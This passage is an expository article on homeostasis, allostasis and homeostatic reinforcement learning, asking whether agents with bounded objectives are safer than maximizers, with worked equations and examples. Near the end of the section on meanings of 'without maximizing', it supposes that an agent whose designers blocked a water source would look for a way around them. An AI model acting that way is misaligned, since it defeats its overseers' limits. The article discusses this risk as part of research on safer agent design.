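# Allostasis and the design of agents that regulate many objectives without maximizing any

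## From constant internal conditions to regulation by prediction

In physiology, allostasis means regulating the body by predicting what it will need and changing the levels of its internal variables to meet that need. The concept grew out of, and partly in opposition to, the older idea of homeostasis, in which the body keeps each vital variable within a livable range and corrects it when it strays. A human body does this for core temperature, blood sugar, blood pressure, oxygen, water and salt at the same time, without maximizing any of them. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) think that agents built on a similar pattern would be safer than agents that maximize one thing. The physiology they would borrow is less settled than outsiders may assume, and the word "allostasis" has at least three meanings.

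### Bernard and Cannon

The French physiologist Claude Bernard (1813–1878) distinguished an animal's external environment from its internal one, the *milieu intérieur*, which consists of the plasma, lymph and other fluids that bathe the tissues. In his last book, published in 1878, he wrote that the constancy of this internal environment is the condition of a free and independent life. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, explain that this much-quoted sentence comes from a comparison of three forms of life. In a seed, life is latent. In plants, invertebrates and cold-blooded animals, it speeds up and slows down with the conditions outside. Birds and mammals stay active through heat and frost because the fluid around their tissues hardly changes. According to Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, readers often miss that Bernard saw stability as the precondition for freedom.

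Bernard's "fixity" allowed for some variation. When he listed what the blood has to preserve (water, heat, oxygen and reserves of energy), he wrote of "relative constancy" for water and called oxygen "more or less constant".

The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined "homeostasis" in 1926, developed the idea in a long 1929 paper and popularized it in his 1932 book *The Wisdom of the Body*. He formed the word from the Greek for "similar" rather than "same", and wrote in the book that it did not mean something "set and immobile". He described normal conditions as ranges. For blood glucose, he put the ordinary range at 70 to 130 milligrams per deciliter. Above 130, some glucose moves into loose connective tissue, and the liver and muscles convert some into glycogen, a storage form. Above 180, sugar spills into the kidneys. Below 70, glycogen turns back into glucose. Serious symptoms appear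 only at around 45, so Cannon called the range from 45 to 70 the margin of safety. For body temperature, he gave a normal daily range of 36.3 to 37.3°C, with danger at 42 to 43°C, where certain proteins in nerve cells coagulate.

This scheme has no single target value. Cannon had already noted in a 1925 paper that some variables drift between limits, perhaps under simple physical and chemical influences, and that the body's more elaborate reactions start only once a variable crosses a limit.

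Cannon described reactions to disturbances already under way, but his account left out anticipation. As Ramsay and Woods (2014) point out in *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation*, he never discussed whether an animal might learn to expect a disturbance and act before it happened, although he knew of Pavlov's work on digestive secretions that begin without any food in the gut.

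### The engineers' set point

The idea of a single target came from engineering, which has a long history of machines that correct themselves. In the third century BC, Ktesibios of Alexandria used a float valve to keep the water level in a clock steady, and in the eighteenth century James Watt's governor kept a steam engine at a constant speed. In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed that all purposeful behavior works on the same principle, negative feedback, and Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) applied the idea to biology.

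A negative feedback loop has a few standard parts. A sensor measures the regulated variable. A comparator subtracts the measurement from a stored reference value, the set point, and the difference is the error signal. The error drives an effector, which is anything that can change the variable, such as shivering or sweating. The physiologist Harold Hammel wrote the rule for body temperature in 1965 as

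$$R - R_0 = \alpha_R\,(T_h - T_{set})$$

where $R$ is the metabolic rate, $R_0$ its resting level, $T_h$ the measured temperature, $T_{set}$ the set point and $\alpha_R$ a constant that fixes how strongly the body responds (a negative one in the case of heat production, since a colder body has to burn more). The response is proportional to the error. One consequence is easy to overlook. If the cold persists and the body needs extra heat to offset it, $R$ has to stay above $R_0$, and by the formula that happens only while $T_h$ sits below $T_{set}$. A purely proportional controller never quite finishes the job.

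The model was precise and easy to teach, and it displaced Cannon's looser account as it spread. Bich and Menatti (2025), in *Homeostasis and Health From Balance to Change*, trace its spread into medicine, ecology, engineering and even architecture. A leading physiology textbook of 1982 defined homeostasis as the maintenance of "static, or constant" conditions and described essentially all the body's control mechanisms as working by negative feedback. In physiology, however, the set point is mostly an "as if" description. Researchers infer it from the value an animal defends, and they have found no central reference signal for body temperature.

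The defended value can also change. A person with a fever shivers and piles on blankets while already hotter than usual, which makes sense only if the body is now defending a higher temperature. A hibernating mammal still regulates its temperature, but around a much lower level. Hammel allowed for such cases with an adjustable set point. In a 1990 book, Nicholas Mrosovsky named the phenomenon rheostasis and called it an elaboration of homeostasis, not a contradiction of it. Martin Moore-Ede, who studied daily rhythms, had already distinguished "reactive" from "predictive" homeostasis in 1986. He did so because many responses require the body to build new proteins, which takes time, so a body that waits for the change will respond too late.

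### Allostasis and the case against error correction

Sterling and Eyer (1988), in *Allostasis*, went further than Mrosovsky would two years later, and proposed to replace homeostasis altogether. Their subject was the illness that follows from chronic arousal, high blood pressure above all, and they glossed their new word as "stability through change". To keep the organism as a whole stable, on their view, the body has to vary all its internal parameters and match them to what the environment demands. Ramsay and Woods reduce the original theory to three tenets:

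1. The most efficient regulation is anticipatory and draws on experience.
2. The defended level of a variable can and should change with circumstances. Someone who lives under constant threat may maintain, and defend, a higher blood pressure than someone who lives in peace.
3. A command center in the brain directs the many responses that bear on one or more variables, so as to reach the best compromise between costs and benefits.

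The last of these takes the theory beyond a thermostat with a movable dial. Sterling, in *Predictive regulation and human design*, gives a small example. Muscles at work need more blood, and it has to come from somewhere. If the gut is empty, the brain can divert blood from the gut; if a meal is in progress, it takes the blood from the kidneys. A separate controller for each organ, blind to the others, could not make that choice. (Whether the brain really contains a single coordinator is another matter, and much of the later evidence on temperature regulation counts against it.)

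Sterling restated the argument in a 2012 paper with the same main title, *Allostasis*. He begins by claiming that the goal of regulation is survival and reproduction, not constancy, and that the body continually adjusts its internal conditions to serve that goal. Regulation therefore has to be efficient, and error correction is inefficient because it starts only after something has gone wrong. Sterling credits prediction with four advantages. Errors become smaller and rarer. The capacities of different organs can match, so that no organ becomes a bottleneck or needs a large safety factor. Systems can share resources, so each needs a smaller reserve. The brain also remembers its errors and uses them to avoid later ones. Much of this happens through behavior. For example, an animal saves energy by moving somewhere warmer before it cools, and saves salt and water by moving somewhere cooler before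 it sweats.

Sterling accepts that feedback loops are everywhere in the body and disputes only that they could be the primary mechanism of regulation. Ramsay and Woods (2016) support him on this point in *Physiological Regulation*, although they do not share his wish to abandon the concept of homeostasis. They observe that a body with only negative feedback would spend its time and energy dealing with emergencies, because regulation would not begin until a disturbance had grown large enough to trigger a reflex. They judge that most regulation happens without negative feedback, through learned responses such as the release of insulin by the pancreas just before a meal.

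*Generic model for biological regulation* (Vihinen, 2022) cites a result that even the best possible feedback circuit in a cell reduces random variation only with the fourth root of the number of control molecules. Halving the variation therefore takes at least $2^4 = 16$ times as many control molecules, and cutting it to a fifth takes at least $5^4 = 625$ times as many. This bound applies to molecular signaling and does not carry over to shivering or thirst, where the drawbacks of feedback are delay and the need to repair damage. Prediction requires a brain, or something that does a brain's work, and a wrong prediction can itself create a disturbance. So the case for prediction is strongest where disturbances are regular enough to learn and take a lot of time or resources to undo.

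### Three meanings of one word

Other researchers quickly adopted the term "allostasis" but changed its meaning. Sterling uses it for healthy regulation that achieves its ends with the fewest resources. Bruce McEwen, a neuroscientist who studied stress hormones, used it for the active process by which an organism adapts to threats and changes in order to maintain homeostasis, so he kept the older concept and treated allostasis as a means to it. He focused on the strain that keeping up such responses over a long time puts on the body, which he and Eliot Stellar named "allostatic load" in 1993. George Koob, who works on addiction, defines an allostatic state as a chronic deviation of the regulatory system from its normal operating level, which makes it close to a disorder.

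Sterling, McEwen and Koob mean very different things by allostasis, as chronically raised blood pressure in a person under long stress shows. For Sterling, the brain has predicted a continuing need for high pressure and is meeting it, so the mechanism is working as it should even if the outcome is bad. McEwen would call the raised pressure an adaptation that helps now but wears out the arteries later. Koob would call the departure from the normal level the allostatic state.

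*The concept of allostasis in biology and biomedicine* (2003) extends the word even further, to all the ways in which animals adjust to events, from migration and molting to unforeseeable storms, so prediction is no longer essential to its meaning. In 2016 Ramsay and Woods reported a common usage that nearly reverses the original one, in which homeostasis means regulation that works and allostasis means the dysfunctional regulation that develops when a body is exposed to drugs, rich food or unrelenting stress. Sterling's sense is the most useful for designing an agent, because it describes a mechanism one could try to build. McEwen and Koob describe how such a mechanism wears down the body and how it goes wrong.

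### Whether allostasis is a new idea

Several physiologists think the new word "allostasis" was a mistake. Roger Carpenter argued in 2004 that it names a vague cluster of concepts that had always belonged to homeostasis. He thought the trouble began in teaching, where negative feedback came to stand for all biological control, so people who rediscovered the other kinds mistook them for new ideas. In *Defining stress as a prelude to mapping its neurocircuitry*, Day (2005) complained that research on the brain's stress pathways suffers from a poorly developed conceptual framework and, as the subtitle "no help from allostasis" indicates, did not think Sterling and McEwen's concept would fix it. Day also objected that all regulation places some burden on the body, so one could as well speak of "homeostatic load", and the existence of a burden cannot distinguish the two concepts.

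Sterling and Eyer argued against a homeostasis with an unchanging set point, which neither Bernard nor Cannon had proposed. On this point, the historical record supports their critics. Hammel and colleagues published a model with an adjustable set point in 1963, 25 years before the word "allostasis" appeared. Billman likewise defends homeostasis as a dynamic process in which higher centers shift a variable's operating range to suit what the animal is doing.

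Bechtel and Bich have made the fullest recent case for keeping the concept of homeostasis and extending it. They read Bernard and Cannon as concerned with maintaining the conditions under which an organism can carry on the activities that keep it alive, and as open-minded about how it does so. Negative feedback is then one means among several, along with shifting targets, daily rhythms and learned anticipation, and none of these needs a rival theory. This purpose also gives a standard for judging changes in a set point, which the idea of a movable set point does not provide by itself. A rise of 1 to 2°C in the defended temperature helps an animal fight an infection and a rise of 4 to 5°C does not, so only the smaller rise counts as good regulation.

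This is a persuasive way to organize the field, but as history it relies on a guess about what two earlier scientists would have accepted. Bechtel and Bich acknowledge that neither of them dealt with organisms that maintain different conditions at different times, and that Cannon recorded the daily swing in body temperature without treating it as an adaptation. They also call it a small but very important step to add that a response to low blood sugar will disturb other variables. Sterling and Eyer took that step and made it central to their theory.

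One defense of allostasis, from Sterling, is that the two models lead doctors to different treatments. *Allostasis* gives the example of high blood pressure with no evident cause. A physician who thinks in terms of homeostasis sees too much salt water in too small a vessel, and prescribes drugs that remove salt and water, widen the vessels and block the reflexes that would counteract the treatment. Sterling argues that the brain has come to expect a need for high pressure and coordinates the kidneys, vessels and salt appetite to produce it, so treatment should reduce the demands on the patient and increase the patient's sense of control. The two treatments do differ, but the difference depends on a factual claim about what drives the pressure, and someone who believes in adjustable set points could make the same claim in terms of homeostasis.

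*A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement* argues that Sterling's principle of allostasis is a new paradigm, but one that can be reconciled with homeostasis. Michael Power and Jay Schulkin treat the two as complementary parts of physiological regulation. Ramsay and Woods accept that the modern concept of homeostasis includes both anticipation and changing levels. They distinguish it from allostasis by whether the body's responses work together or against one another.

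Most of this disagreement is about terminology, but part of it is about what regulation is for. Bechtel and Bich hold that an organism regulates to maintain itself, while Sterling holds that it regulates to survive and reproduce. An animal that depletes its own reserves to raise its young fails by the first standard but may do well by the second.

### Maximizers and agents with bounded objectives

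AI researchers come to this literature with a different problem. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by reward, usually aims to make the discounted sum of future rewards as large as possible. The ideal product of such training is a maximizer, an agent that always takes the action $a$ with the highest expected value of some quantity $Q$:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}[\,Q \mid a\,]$$

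Suppose an agent maximizes $Q$, the amount of clean water in storage. The thousandth tank adds as much to $Q$ as the first, so the agent never has enough. Anything its designers left out of $Q$, such as the river it draws on or the neighbors' wells, matters to it only as a means or an obstacle. A weak agent of this kind may do little harm, but a capable one is more worrying because it can find ways to get more water that its designers never thought to forbid.

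A bounded objective has an "enough" level, beyond which more brings no benefit or does harm. The same agent might have to keep between 40 and 60 tanks full, the river above a minimum flow and its own power use below a ceiling. Once 60 tanks are full, filling another gains it nothing and may count against it. Surplus water adds no value, so it cannot make up for a dry river. The proposal is to give agents many bounded objectives, much as a body regulates many variables, instead of one unbounded quantity to maximize.

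The distinction concerns the agent's goal and doesn't limit how much effort the agent puts into it. An agent that aims only to keep the tanks from ever falling below 40 can still keep building walls, spare pumps and spare power plants to make that slightly less likely, as long as the river and the power supply stay within their limits.

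## Writing bounded targets as an objective

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward, a single number after every step, so a requirement such as "keep between 40 and 60 tanks full" must first be converted into one. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) developed what has become the usual way to do this in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. The two computational neuroscientists wanted to explain how animals learn to feed and warm themselves, but their method works for anything with variables to regulate. Other researchers have since used it to train simulated agents and robots.

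### From internal state to reward

The method starts by treating the agent's internal state as a point in a space with one dimension per regulated variable, $H_t = (h_{1,t}, \dots, h_{N,t})$. For an animal the dimensions might be glucose, temperature and salt. For the water-storing agent of the previous section, they would be full tanks, river flow and power use. The set point $H^*$ is another point in the same space. The drive is a measure of how far apart the two are:

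$$D(H_t) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

It is zero at the set point and grows in every direction away from it. An outcome such as a meal shifts the state by some amount $K_t$, so that $H_{t+1} = H_t + K_t$, and the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

A meal earns a hungry agent a positive reward if it brings the agent closer to its set point, but the same meal earns a full agent a negative reward. The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943 that reward is the reduction of a need, and Keramati and Gutkin combined this idea with modern learning algorithms.

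Suppose $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, and two variables are 3 units and 1 unit below their set points. The drive is $\sqrt{3^4 + 1^4} = \sqrt{82} \approx 9.06$. Adding one unit to the first variable lowers the drive to $\sqrt{2^4 + 1^4} \approx 4.12$, for a reward of 4.93. Adding one unit to the second variable eliminates its deficit but lowers the drive only to 9.00, for a reward of about 0.06. The agent will therefore address the largest deviation first, even without explicit priorities.

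The rewards depend heavily on the exponents. With $m = n = 1$ the drive is the sum of the deviations, and a unit on either variable gives a reward of exactly 1. With $m = n = 2$ the drive is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, and the two rewards are 0.93 and 0.16. The 2014 paper mistakenly states that $m = n = 1$ gives the Euclidean distance. Keramati and Gutkin's 2011 conference paper, *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, has the correct values, $m = n = 2$, and so does *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025).

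Keramati and Gutkin prefer $n > m > 1$ because the drive then reproduces several habits of real animals:

- Below the set point, a larger outcome is more rewarding than a smaller one.
- The same outcome is worth more to a needier agent. With a single variable and the exponents above, the drive is the square of the deviation, so one unit is worth 5 at a deficit of 3 and only 1 at a deficit of 1.
- A deficit in one variable lowers the reward for correcting another. If the second variable in the example were also 3 units short, the unit that earned 4.93 would earn 2.88. Hunger likewise suppresses sexual behavior, and a lack of calcium reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus.
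- The agent avoids risk. At a deficit of 3 in a single variable, a certain unit earns 5, while a coin toss between nothing and two units earns 0 or 8, which averages 4.

The formula also contains the "enough" level that makes the objective bounded. At a deficit of 3, an outcome of $k$ units gives a reward of $6k - k^2$, which peaks at 3 units, falls to zero at 6 and is negative beyond that. Several earlier models multiplied the size of an outcome by the level of deprivation, so a bigger meal was always better for a hungry agent.

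One reviewer of Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper objected, in the peer reviews that *eLife* published, that free parameters like $n$ and $m$ undermine the paper's claim to say how an animal ought to behave. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution sets these parameters. If a species has come to occupy each internal state with a probability proportional to $e^{-D(H)}$, the drive measures how unusual a state is for that species. Yoshida and colleagues mention another proposal, which ties the shape of the drive to the animal's chance of survival in each state. An artificial agent has no evolutionary history, so its designers have to choose the exponents. In the example above, their choice determines whether a unit of the first variable is worth the same as a unit of the second, about six times as much, or about ninety times as much.

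### Why seeking this reward keeps the agent stable

The central result of the theory is that an agent that collects as much of this reward as it can also stays as close as it can to its set point. The proof takes two lines of algebra. Write $D_t$ for the drive at step $t$, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes each later reward count for less. The discounted sum of rewards is

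$$(D_0 - D_1) + \gamma (D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2 (D_2 - D_3) + \dots$$

Every drive after $D_0$ appears twice, once as the end of a step and once as the start of the next. Collecting the terms gives

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1 - \gamma)\big(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots\big)$$

The agent cannot change its starting drive $D_0$, and $1 - \gamma$ is positive, so the behavior that maximizes the left side also minimizes the discounted sum of later drives.

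Keramati and Gutkin assume that every path ends at the set point. If an episode stops somewhere else after $w$ steps, a term $-\gamma^{w-1} D_w$ remains. This equals what the agent would lose by staying at its final drive forever, so an agent trained in short episodes has a strong incentive to be near its set point when the episode ends. The result also holds for an agent that runs forever if its drive has an upper limit, because discounting then shrinks this term to zero.

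The total therefore cannot exceed $D_0$, and the agent reaches that limit only if it gets to the set point at once and stays there. The agent is still a maximizer, but its score is bounded. Unlike the water hoarder of the previous section, it can lower its score but not raise it once it has reached its set point.

That limit comes from the designer's choice of a drive with a lowest value, not from the algebra. The terms cancel in the same way for any function of the state. If the drive were the negative of the amount of stored water, the reward would be the gain in water, and the agent would again hoard without limit. When Keramati and Gutkin resubmitted the paper, a reviewer made the related point that their definition of the drive already assumes that reward and stability go together. The objection is fair, but the result is still useful in practice because it lets engineers use any standard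 reinforcement learning algorithm on a problem about deviations.

The equivalence also requires the agent to estimate correctly, on average, how much an outcome will reduce its drive. Keramati and Gutkin propose that an animal makes this estimate from the taste of food, before digestion. They cite an experiment with thirsty animals that had learned to peck a key for water. The animals switched to a new key when it delivered water to the mouth, but showed no interest when the same amount went straight into the stomach. Their simulated agents behaved the same way, because the reward came from the estimate while the internal state followed the real intake. An artificial agent with a biased water gauge would work just as hard but hold its stock at the wrong level.

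### What discounting does

At $\gamma = 1$ the factor $1 - \gamma$ is zero, and the sum of rewards is the first drive minus the last. For example, an agent could return from a drive of 4 to the set point directly, through drives of 2, 0 and 0, or by a detour through 12, 6 and 0. Without discounting, both routes earn a total of 4, because the agent on the detour later regains what it lost at the first step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the direct route earns 3.80 and the detour 2.26.

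Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to stay stable. One reviewer objected that a body that heats up to 45°C never gets the chance to cool down again, so the unpunished detour is an artifact of the formalism. The reviewer considered an unpredictable future a more plausible reason to discount. In response, Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only possible explanation.

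For artificial agents, the reviewer seems to be right that the problem comes from the formalism. If the designer penalizes the agent by its current drive at every step, so that $r_t = -D_{t+1}$, each moment of an excursion lowers the total reward, and discounting is unnecessary over any fixed number of steps. Discounting becomes essential only when the reward is a *change* in drive. There is still a practical reason to reward changes. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared several homeostatic rewards from earlier work, using agents that controlled a simulated body's movements, and the difference in drive performed best.

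A theorem about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner, suggests why. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can give every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, without changing which behavior is best. With $\Phi = -D$, the homeostatic reward splits into two parts:

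$$D_t - D_{t+1} = \big(D_t - \gamma D_{t+1}\big) - (1-\gamma) D_{t+1}$$

The part in brackets has the form in the theorem, so it can guide learning without changing which behavior is best. The other part defines the task by applying a small penalty at every step for any remaining drive. At $\gamma = 1$ this penalty disappears, leaving only the part in brackets, which does not define a task.

The guidance works only if the penalty for moving away equals the reward for moving closer. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides about the theorem, Klassen (2016) quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm on an agent learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded the agent for driving toward a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around the starting point. Similarly, an agent rewarded for eating when hungry, but not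 penalized for becoming hungry, could increase its reward by starving itself between meals.

Discounting also has a drawback. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a deviation 100 steps ahead counts about 1/34,000 as much as one at the next step, so the agent will accept a disastrous deviation in the distant future to avoid a small one now. Designers can bring $\gamma$ closer to 1, but they can't set it to 1.

Keramati and Gutkin answered the 45°C objection with a simulation. Their learner started with no knowledge and could move a single internal variable up or down one unit at a time. One agent, starting 30 units from its set point, never strayed further than 40 units in a million trials. A long run of random steps in one direction is unlikely, and whenever the agent steps back, it has already learned that the step outward was punishing. But among 100,000 such agents run for 1,500 trials each, the largest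 deviation was 61 units, so a lethal limit at 50 would have killed at least one. The deviations also stayed limited in a version without discounting, where the total reward does not penalize excursions at all, so the learning process itself must have been a large part of what limited them.

### Bodies that change on their own

The original model left the internal state fixed whenever the agent did nothing. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, pointed out that such an agent could reach its set point once and then stop for good. They built a version in continuous time, in which the state also drifts because the body uses up its resources. The reward is the speed at which the drive falls, $r(t) = -\,dD/dt$, and integration by parts takes the place of the cancelling sum:

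$$V(t) = D(t) + \ln(\gamma)\, J(t), \qquad J(t) = \int_t^{\infty} \gamma^{\,s-t} D(s)\, ds$$

Here $V$ is the discounted reward from time $t$ onward, and $J$ is the discounted drive over the same period. Since $\ln \gamma$ is negative, $V$ is again largest when $J$ is smallest. For $\gamma = 0.9$ this factor is $-0.105$, close to the $-0.1$ of the step-by-step formula. At $\gamma = 1$ it is zero, so discounting is again necessary.

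In a later version, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) put an agent in a square field with two resources at fixed places and set points of 1 and 2. The agent could walk, run, eat and sleep, and too much exertion forced it to rest. One neural network learned to predict how the agent's body and surroundings would change, and another estimated $J$. During early exploration, both internal levels fell to zero and below. By 6,000 iterations the agent was roughly holding the first resource at its set point, by 8,000 it was approaching the second, and at 14,000 it walked straight to whichever resource it needed. The simulation had no other agents and no random events, so it is a proof of concept and provides little evidence about harder environments.

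An agent with a bounded objective can have enough of something, but drift moves it away from its target whenever it does nothing, so it has to keep acting. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which uses the same reward multiplied by a constant, considers a harsher case called vulnerability, in which an agent in poor condition is also less able to look after itself. A large deviation may then be impossible to reverse, much as the reviewer had said about overheating.

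Yoshida and colleagues describe a control problem in which the objective depends only on the agent's internal state, but the agent's actions mostly affect the world outside. The agent therefore has to regulate itself indirectly, by going where the resources are. An agent that minimizes deviation over a long period may let it grow for a while. In their example of fever, an infection drives temperature away from its usual level, the heat helps to clear the infection, and both variables then recover. The agent can also act before a disturbance arrives, as when simulated animals learned to warm themselves at a cue that predicted a chilling dose of ethanol. Yoshida and colleagues note that such behavior looks allostatic even though the set point never moves.

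Learning becomes harder as the number of internal variables grows, though. An action's value depends on both the agent's internal state and its surroundings, so the agent has to learn about every combination of the two. Five variables with ten levels each, in a world of 100 locations, give ten million combinations. In 2011 Keramati and Gutkin thought this would make learning close to impossible in practice without a way to exploit the problem's structure. Deep neural networks have since helped, and according to Yoshida and colleagues, homeostatic agents have learned from camera images, controlled continuous movements and run on real robots. But Laurencon and colleagues still listed the number of internal variables as an obstacle in 2024.

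### Points, bands and squared penalties

Cannon described many bodily variables in terms of ranges, but the drive function measures distance from a single point. The survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) found that most implementations use the plain difference between a variable and its set point, although designers may choose any measure of distance. The proof above works for any of them, including one with a flat region in the middle. For the water-storing agent, three natural choices are a point target of 50 tanks, a band from 40 to 60 with no penalty inside it, and a squared penalty around 50:

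| Full tanks | Point: distance from 50 | Band: distance outside 40–60 | Squared distance from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 51 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 70 | 20 | 10 | 400 |

With a point target, the fifty-first tank is as bad as the seventieth, since each adds 1 to the penalty. In a world with any randomness the stock is hardly ever exactly 50, so the agent almost always has a reason to correct something. The squared penalty is small for small errors and very large for large ones. If acting carries any penalty of its own, the agent will leave an error of one tank uncorrected, yet it may do a lot to prevent a big deviation. All three scores limit how much the agent can gain but not how much it can lose.

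A band lets the agent do nothing while it stays inside, which helps if the worry is an agent that does too much. It also comes closest to Cannon's account of blood glucose. However, the penalty inside the band is the same at 59 tanks as at 50, so a learner gets no warning until it crosses the edge. If storms or droughts are common, an agent that looks ahead will learn to keep some distance from the edge, in effect setting its own target inside the band.

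The three also differ when some maximizing remains in the objective. Suppose the agent earns a small bonus for each full tank, perhaps because someone buys the water. With a point target, a bonus of half a point per tank leaves the agent at 50, because the penalty for another tank exceeds the bonus, but a bonus of two points makes it fill tanks without limit. The band is weaker because even the tiniest bonus moves the agent up to 60, and two points again make it fill tanks without limit. Under the squared penalty, a bonus of two points moves the agent only from 50 to 51 tanks. The squared penalty is therefore the safest of the three against a bonus that the designers underestimated, though even a small bonus moves the agent slightly above its target.

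Keramati and Gutkin use this last effect to model overeating. They add a constant $T$ to the reward for very tasty food and show that, with a squared drive, the agent behaves as if its set point had risen by $T/2K$, where $K$ is the food's nutritional content. Simulated agents that started out hungry and ate ordinary food settled at the set point, while those that ate the tasty food settled above it.

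Behavior can reveal which kind of target an animal has. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that pressed a lever for 1 gram of a substance during the first hour and 0.125 grams during the second. An agent that tries to stay *above* a level, as in older models of regulation, goes directly from slow, steady pressing to fast, steady pressing. An agent that tries to stay *close* to a level waits its usual interval, finds the dose too small, presses in a rapid burst until it has caught up, and then slows to a steady rate. Keramati and Gutkin offered the burst as a testable prediction.

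### Three meanings of "without maximizing"

A body regulates many variables "without maximizing any of them", a phrase that can mean three different things to people who want to build agents on that model. The weakest meaning is that no variable is worth increasing forever. Homeostatic reinforcement learning achieves this unless someone adds a bonus too large for the penalty to offset.

A stronger meaning of "without maximizing any" is that the agent has no single score. The standard homeostatic agent fails this test because its drive combines all its variables into one number. Yoshida and colleagues describe an alternative by Dulberg and colleagues, who gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete over the next action. This modular agent coped better with complex environments. Still, each learner maximizes its own reward, and the agent needs a rule to settle the competition.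 If that rule adds up the rewards all the learners expect from each action and picks the action with the highest total, the agent is again maximizing a single score.

The third meaning is that nothing searches for the best option. For example, water flows into a tank at a constant rate $q$ and leaks out at a rate $ch$, proportional to its level $h$. The level settles at a balance point, $q/c$, without a stored target or a decision. Keramati and Gutkin argue that the lack of a search makes no mathematical difference, because one can write down an energy function whose minimum is at the balance point and call it a drive. For the tank, that function is $E(h) = \tfrac{c}{2}(h - q/c)^2$, and the level moves down its slope.

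Their point correctly describes where the water settles, but it leaves out what happens when conditions change. If the leak doubles, the level halves and stays there. A homeostatic agent with the same leak and a fixed set point would look for more water, and if its designers had blocked the nearest source, it would look for a way around them.

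## Feedback loops and the absence of a central controller

A homeostatic agent with a leaking tank compares the water level with a target and looks for more water when the level is too low. How well this feedback loop works depends on how strongly the agent responds to the difference and how old its information is.

### Why delay destabilizes a loop

Let $x_t$ be a variable's deviation from its target at step $t$. A loop that corrects a fraction $k$ of the deviation at every step follows the rule

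$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_t$$

so each step multiplies the deviation by $1-k$. At $k = 0.5$ the deviation halves, and at $k = 1$ it disappears in one step. Between 1 and 2 the loop overcorrects and the deviation changes sign every time, but it still shrinks. Only above 2 is each overshoot bigger than the last. The loop is therefore stable for any $k$ between 0 and 2.

If the measurement arrives one step late, the rule becomes

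$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_{t-1}$$

and the loop is stable only for $k$ between 0 and 1. With $k = 1.2$, the two loops respond very differently to a sudden disturbance of 10 units:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 10 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-step delay | 10 | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 12.9 | −10.1 | −25.5 |

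By step 2 the delayed loop has overshot slightly, to −2. But it is still acting on the reading of 10 from step 1, so it subtracts another 12. Each swing is about a third larger than the one before.

The limit of 1 comes from substituting $x_t = z^t$, which gives $z^2 - z + k = 0$. For $k$ above 1/4, the roots are complex with magnitude $\sqrt{k}$, so the deviation oscillates and its swings change by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ per step. The swings grow once $k$ exceeds 1. Longer delays lower the limit. With a delay of $d$ steps, the limit is $2\sin\!\big(\pi/(4d+2)\big)$, or about 0.62 for two steps and 0.15 for ten.

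A designer can always stabilize a delayed loop by making it weaker, but this slows its recovery. With a delay of one step, recovery is fastest at $k = 0.25$, where the deviation only about halves each step, whereas an undelayed loop can remove it at once. A controller that predicts the deviation can avoid this slowdown by acting before the deviation appears instead of waiting to measure it.

### The search for the body's thermostat

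Physiologists took the engineering model furthest in the study of body temperature. In the standard version, sensors in the skin and deeper in the body all send signals to one circuit in the central nervous system, which switches on heating or cooling. John Bligh argued that without such a circuit the body might do both at once. To prevent this, in the models Ramsay and Woods describe, a signal that switched on one effector also inhibited its opposite, much as the nervous system keeps the muscles that bend a joint from contracting against those that straighten it. In 1986 Smullin built a physical model of the circuit that regulated temperature efficiently, which proved that the design could work but not that animals use it.

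There is evidence that body temperature has no single controller. In 1973 Carlisle and Ingram changed the temperatures of an animal's spinal cord and hypothalamus, the brain region usually described as the thermostat, in opposite directions. The animal's heating and cooling responses switched on at the same time, whereas a single controller would have combined the two readings and produced one response. Evelyn Satinoff concluded in 1978 that each loop from sensor to effector has its own integrator, and that body temperature reflects the arithmetic sum of the active loops' effects. She conceded that a normal animal in a hot or cold place would never show such opposed responses.

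Andrej Romanovsky offered an explanation in 2007 for why the loops normally look coordinated even if no controller coordinates them. Every loop affects core temperature, which in turn affects each loop's sensor. When one effector warms the body, the others switch on or off at their own thresholds, without any message passing between them.

A simple invented body shows how this works. At rest it produces 15 units of heat, and it loses one unit for every degree by which its core is warmer than the air. In a room at 22°C it settles at 37°C with no regulation at all. Now add two independent loops. Shivering adds 20 units of heat for each degree below 36.8°C, and sweating removes 20 units for each degree above 37.2°C. In a room at 12°C, the core settles where heat production equals heat loss:

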